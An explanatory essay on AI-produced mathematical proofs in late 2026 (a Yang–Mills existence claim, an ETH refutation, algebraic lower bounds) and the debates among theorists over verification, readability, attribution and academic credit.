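$$\exp\Big(\frac{2}{g^2}\sum_{p}\mathrm{Re}\,\mathrm{tr}\,U_p\Big),$$

where $U_p$ is the product of the matrices around a small square $p$ and $g$ is the strength of the interaction. On a grid with ten points in each of the four directions, every prediction is an ordinary integral over 320,000 variables, so there is no doubt that this version of the theory exists.

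The difficulty is to let $a$ shrink to zero and the grid fill all of space and time. The strength $g$ has to change along the way, roughly as

$$\frac{1}{g^2} \approx \frac{11}{8\pi^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{a\Lambda},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a fixed energy scale. The interaction therefore becomes weaker at shorter distances, a property called asymptotic freedom. David Gross, who chairs the panel examining OpenAI's result, shared his Nobel Prize for discovering it. To prove existence by this route, one has to show that the correlations between measurements at fixed distances approach definite limits.

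The limits must also satisfy a set of axioms. For example, they must not depend on a choice of direction, and they must allow one to construct quantum states with non-negative probabilities and energies. A theory of particles that never interact also satisfies the usual axioms, so an existence proof must also show that the limit is Yang–Mills theory, the general kind of theory to which QCD without quarks belongs. Gross's panel found that OpenAI's first formal theorem was weak on this point, but OpenAI's submission later passed the panel's stronger tests.

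### The Millennium problem and the mass gap

The Yang–Mills Millennium problem has two parts. The first is to construct a non-trivial quantum Yang–Mills theory in four-dimensional spacetime for every compact simple gauge group, a class of symmetry groups that includes SU(3). The second is to prove that each of these theories has a mass gap, which means that for some $\Delta>0$, every state other than the vacuum has energy at least $\Delta$. Correlations between two points at a distance $r$ then fall off at least as fast as $e^{-\Delta r}$.

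The mass gap is surprising because waves in the classical version of the theory have no mass and move at the speed of light. Computer calculations on finite grids give a gap for SU(3) of somewhat less than twice the mass of a proton, but they do not prove that the gap remains in the limit.

OpenAI's heading and the title of the panel's statements mention only existence. Existence without a mass gap would be a historic result but would not solve the Millennium problem. 爱范儿 describes the model's text as a proof of a Millennium problem, which goes further than the announcement. DoNews says more cautiously that the result involves one of the seven problems. QCD also differs from the theory in the prize problem because it includes quarks. If some of the quarks had no mass, for instance, physicists would expect QCD to contain massless particles and therefore to have no gap.

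The Standard Model combines QCD with the theory of the weak and electromagnetic forces. Some of its interactions, including part of electromagnetism, become stronger at shorter distances, so most physicists doubt that the model has a limit of its own as $a$ goes to zero. This is probably why OpenAI's heading refers to "completions of the Standard Model". A completion is a larger theory that agrees with the Standard Model at the energies of present experiments and remains consistent at all shorter distances. The heading therefore does not imply that the Standard Model exists by itself in the same sense as QCD.

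### What physicists can now read

Physicists have been able to read all the material since November 25, when the panel released it without assessing it. They still need to work out the ideas in the manuscripts, including how much those ideas draw on earlier constructions.

Scientific American quoted Roland Bauerschmidt as saying that no one understands "these papers", but the quote does not specify which papers. He most likely meant the physics manuscripts, since he is a mathematician who works on statistical mechanics and quantum field theory. The other proofs were also better understood. By November, Xiangyu Wang had explained the proof of local smoothing lemma by lemma, and several complexity theorists had published their own accounts of the ETH refutation. Bauerschmidt's remark is therefore not good evidence that nobody understands the ETH proofs.

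OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, which appeared on November 15, is easy to confuse with the existence proof OpenAI released the same month. Its guest author, Nathaniel Craig, is a particle physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI. He worked with the model GPT-6 Astra on a way to put the whole Standard Model on a grid.

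This is harder than for QCD because the weak force acts only on left-handed particles, those whose spin is related to their motion in one of two ways. The simplest grid versions of the equations give every left-handed particle an unwanted right-handed partner. Better versions remove the partners but leave a phase, a complex number of size 1, undetermined for each configuration of the fields. These phases have to be consistent across all configurations.

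Craig calls the construction a candidate definition. It would specify the Standard Model on a grid with fixed spacing, but an existence proof has to show what happens as the spacing goes to zero. The post therefore neither releases nor confirms the result OpenAI gave to Gross's panel.

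## How complexity theorists responded, and the dispute over expertise

Most complexity theorists who commented in the first week accepted the refutation without having checked it. Scott Aaronson, a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, mentioned it on October 26 at the end of his blog post *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson 2026). His students had just brought the news to his office. He expressed fatigue but no doubt about the result: "Even as we struggle to digest the previous courses, the endless buffet continues!" On October 28, Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that he had not verified the proof but that it was "safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast".

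The people closest to the proof were more careful. Ryan Williams, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who were examining it, wrote of a "claimed refutation" in their *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, and Szeider qualified his conclusions with "if the result holds". They had more to lose than a blogger, since readers could easily have taken a confident sentence from the three examiners as a verdict on a proof the three had only begun to study.

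Bill Gasarch's views shifted over the same weeks. On October 18, after OpenAI released 722 papers, he wrote in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026) that Lean had a good track record but that this was uncharted territory. He expected people to read the proofs eventually and repair them where necessary. On November 1 he assumed that the ETH and 3SUM proofs were correct, while noting that experts were looking at them. Of the four hardness assumptions he had favoured, three had turned out to be false and one, the Unique Games Conjecture, true, so he scored himself "1-for-4".

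By November 25, Aaronson was assuming that any proof released directly by OpenAI or Anthropic was correct unless someone showed otherwise. That is reasonable for proofs with Lean code, like the two ETH proofs, but too generous for the rest, since three of OpenAI's October papers had to be retracted because of a sign error.

Research papers also moved from caution to acceptance, at different speeds depending on whether their results relied on the refutation. Pasin Manurangsi replaced ETH with a weaker hypothesis in his paper on October 27, one day after the announcement. This was safe because a lower bound that follows from the weaker hypothesis is valid whether or not ETH is false. Several papers that appeared in November use the new algorithms to solve other problems, so their results depend on the refutation being right. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass wrote their own proof, so their paper does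 not depend on either company's.

Erik Demaine had just published a book with Gasarch and Mohammad Hajiaghayi on proving problems hard, including the consequences of ETH. Fortnow called the book "badly timed". Demaine's group at MIT then wrote *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, which keeps many ETH-based reductions usable by replacing ETH with an older hypothesis.

### Expectations about P versus NP

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reported on November 24 that the refutation had led him to lower his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%.

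This is a small change for a hypothesis so widely believed. If P = NP, ETH is certainly false. Let $q$ be the probability that ETH is false if P ≠ NP. Someone who starts at 97% and learns only that ETH is false should then believe P = NP with probability

$$\frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.97\,q}.$$

With $q = 0.1$ this is about 24%. Getting 5% requires a $q$ of about 0.59, which would mean he had thought ETH more likely false than true. Aaronson does not explain his numbers, but there is a good reason for a small change. Besides learning that ETH is false, he learned that an algorithm reduces the exponent by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{\log n}$, and such an algorithm is not much more surprising if P ≠ NP than if P = NP.

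He went back up to 96% because of a different result. On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP that theorists had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. The conjecture is about circuits that add and multiply. Such circuits can compute the determinant of an $n \times n$ matrix with polynomially many gates. The permanent is the same sum with every minus sign changed to a plus, and Anthropic proved that it needs at least

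$$e^{c(\ln n)^{4/3}}$$

gates for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI's bound has $5/4$ in place of $4/3$. Both grow faster than any fixed power of $n$, though only just. With $c = 1$, Anthropic's bound overtakes $n^{10}$ when $\ln n$ reaches 1,000, or $n \approx 10^{434}$. The best known circuits have about $2^n$ gates.

OpenAI announced two more lower bounds the next evening. One showed that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly $9/4$, and the other determined, up to lower-order factors, how many linear gates a Fourier transform needs. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote on November 25 that he had never expected a lower bound above 2 for matrix multiplication to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. He now had a strong intuition, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was close.

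Fortnow disagreed eight days later. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) lists three beliefs that he says have not wavered: that P ≠ NP, that he will not live to see a proof "by man or machine", and that he would be happy to be wrong about either. A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network of feasible size with every possible setting of its weights. Fortnow thinks that nobody understands computation well enough to do this, and that AI models have no good approaches to build on.

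A reader named Patrick replied in the comments that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research. He compared P versus NP to the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which must once have looked hopeless too, since proving it meant ruling out every possible better arrangement. His comparison addresses the complaint that there are too many algorithms to rule out, but mathematicians would still need a method for doing so.

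The November lower bounds are the best evidence that a proof of P ≠ NP might exist. Aaronson thinks the VP ≠ VNP proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier, a well-known obstacle, because they end with diagonalization, the technique of constructing an object that differs from everything on a list. But all three results are about circuits restricted to algebraic operations, and neither he nor Fortnow explains how to extend them to arbitrary programs. The ETH refutation hardly bears on this disagreement because it is an algorithm, whereas a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-complete problems.

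I would not put much weight on either forecast. In January 2026 Gasarch expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in ten to twenty years, and one came about seven months later. Computational Complexity published a post in October titled "Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were".

### The case for releasing the proofs and the case against

OpenAI argues that a manuscript nobody understands yet is still worth releasing, provided that expert "shepherds" organize the work of understanding it. The October 6 release had no shepherds, but *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI published those papers on the recommendation of an advisory group that includes Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten.

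Some mathematicians objected to the October 6 release itself. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned it, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson answered by imagining G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan. He also argued that people who understood the new ideas in those papers could use them in many ways, some of them practical. This is a good reason to publish the proofs and also to make them readable, and the critics had a stronger case about readability.

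On October 8, Sophie Huiberts, who works on the theory of optimization algorithms, argued in *Community and Company* (Huiberts) that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to the field to explain what they did, say which steps are new and which are well known, and improve on poor earlier explanations. Huiberts accused OpenAI of neglecting all of this and of publishing manuscripts with errors, missing attribution and inconsistent formatting.

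Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, had a similar experience when she tried to read OpenAI's proof of it on the evening of the release. She texted Aaronson, her husband, that it felt like the work of someone on psychedelics, with "lots of name dropping of previous work" that the text did not explain. A paper can therefore cite many references and still have the fault Huiberts describes, because a list of references does not show which idea came from where.

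Huiberts also accuses OpenAI of scooping its own customers. OpenAI says its internal model took an average of three hours to produce each of the October results. Huiberts thinks experts could probably get the same results from the public models and would write them up properly, but OpenAI posts its own version while they are still writing. Huiberts links to a paper whose authors lost priority in this way that same day.

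The day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao warned that even a rumour of someone's project can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first (quoted in Willison 2026). He feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions. So far, at least some have hurried to publish instead. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Computational complexity* lists an October 7 article about three computer scientists who rushed out a milestone result because they had heard that an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was coming.

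### How long the explanations took

Huiberts's complaints predate the ETH announcement, so the refutation is a test of whether they still applied. OpenAI had improved on readability. Its team rewrote the model's first version before releasing it, and outsiders soon produced simpler proofs. The table compares how quickly outside experts explained this proof and two other AI proofs in theoretical computer science.

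| Result | Proof announced | First explanations by outside experts | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | October 6 | Moshkovitz's talks in Berkeley, last week of October | About three weeks |
| Refutation of ETH | October 26 | O'Donnell and Kintali, by October 28 | Two days |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | First week of November | Written exposition by Blanc, Docter, Strassle and Tan, by November 8 | A few days at most |

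The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about the limits of quantum speedups. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with an internal Claude model and told Aaronson several weeks before the announcement, on condition that he keep it secret. By the time the public heard, experts had already gone over the proof and understood it. Because of the delay, readers had a good explanation almost as soon as the proof was announced, but other researchers had kept working on a problem that was already solved.

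Explaining a proof can take a lot of work. Moshkovitz, who was on sabbatical, spent essentially all her time for several weeks on the Unique Games proof. She worked with Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, with Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues, and with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. On November 4 she lectured on the proof in Austin for three hours, to nearly 200 people in person and online, without reaching the part called the soundness analysis. If each of the 372 groups of papers in that release took one expert four weeks, they would take nearly 29 years in total. Most are probably easier than this one, but the models needed only about 1,100 hours.

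The ETH proof was easier to explain partly because a weaker bound was enough. Someone explaining the Unique Games proof cannot weaken the result in the same way, because a construction that falls short of the conjecture proves a different result.

### What people added

Besides translating the manuscript, Moshkovitz identified its main innovation as a new kind of error-correcting code, which she calls "Hadamard with a noise test", and explained where earlier attempts with older codes had got stuck. She also picked out two smaller tricks that might be useful elsewhere. Huiberts wanted this kind of information from the prover.

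With ETH, outsiders likewise worked out the size thresholds, the faster simulation of nondeterministic machines and a replacement hypothesis. But people had help from AI models with some of the explaining. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT, and Majdoddin used Claude. Fortnow also asked Claude for a more readable version of the Unique Games proof and had one by October 18, which led Gasarch to ask why OpenAI had not done the same.

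Experts mattered most in deciding what was worth explaining, what to leave out and which consequences to pursue. The record therefore does not support a simple division in which models prove theorems and people explain them. Mark Braverman, a theorist at Princeton, builds a programme on this role for experts in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026). He complains that the usual question, what will happen to mathematics, makes mathematicians into spectators, and he wants them to ask what they want to make happen. Aaronson, who published the essay on December 4, summarizes its theme as people imposing their will about which mathematics is interesting and worth doing.

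Huiberts's complaint about attribution was partly justified. Gross's panel found that OpenAI's physics material, released under the same announcement as the ETH proof, did not properly credit the work it built on. The complaint about scooping fits ETH less well, because most theorists believed the hypothesis, so few can have been trying to refute it. Competition began after the refutation, over consequences such as the algorithm for Exact-One Hitting Set, where an online catalogue was ahead of Chen, Jiang and Zhu.

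### Credit, jobs and publication

Huiberts explains in a footnote to the essay why losing priority matters so much. Huiberts's most visible paper, written with a co-author named Daniel, improved some running-time bounds, mostly with ideas already in the literature. Its real contribution was that people could read it, unlike the notoriously opaque earlier work, and it still gains more citations per year than later papers. Yet Huiberts says the time spent writing it well would have been hard to justify without the better bounds.

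Researchers used to explain a new theorem as part of getting credit for proving it. If a company posts the theorem first, they can get credit only for the explanation. An established professor like O'Donnell can put an exposition on his web page without worrying about how a committee will count it, but a doctoral student can't. Students had also built research programmes around problems that AI has now solved. Aaronson says this of his own conjecture, for which students and experts had proved many special cases, some very recently.

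On November 19 Fortnow and Gasarch, in a *Computational Complexity* section headed "How Will We Judge?", raised the problem of how to compare candidates, which universities still have to do for doctoral admissions, hiring, tenure and promotion. Conferences also face the problem of judging, and Rocco Servedio, Ran Canetti and Yuval Rabani are surveying theorists about how FOCS, one of the field's two leading conferences, should change now that AI can prove theorems better than people.

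One partial answer is to state who did what, as Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did in November when they posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, a set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the vertices of a graph. Whether such an algorithm existed had been an open question for decades. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas entirely, and that they had verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it. They used GPT-6.2 Astra, which is publicly available, so their paper is close to what Huiberts had in mind, with experts getting a result from a public model and taking responsibility for the text. A hiring committee that counts only new ideas would still give them little credit for it.

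The other proposal, from AGMAI, is that the companies help pay for interpretation. The three ETH examiners took no payment, but for explanation alone, independence matters less when Lean has already checked the theorem. A company could therefore fund students and postdocs to write expositions with little risk to the reliability of the result. The funding would need to leave them free to report missing credit, which Lean does not check.
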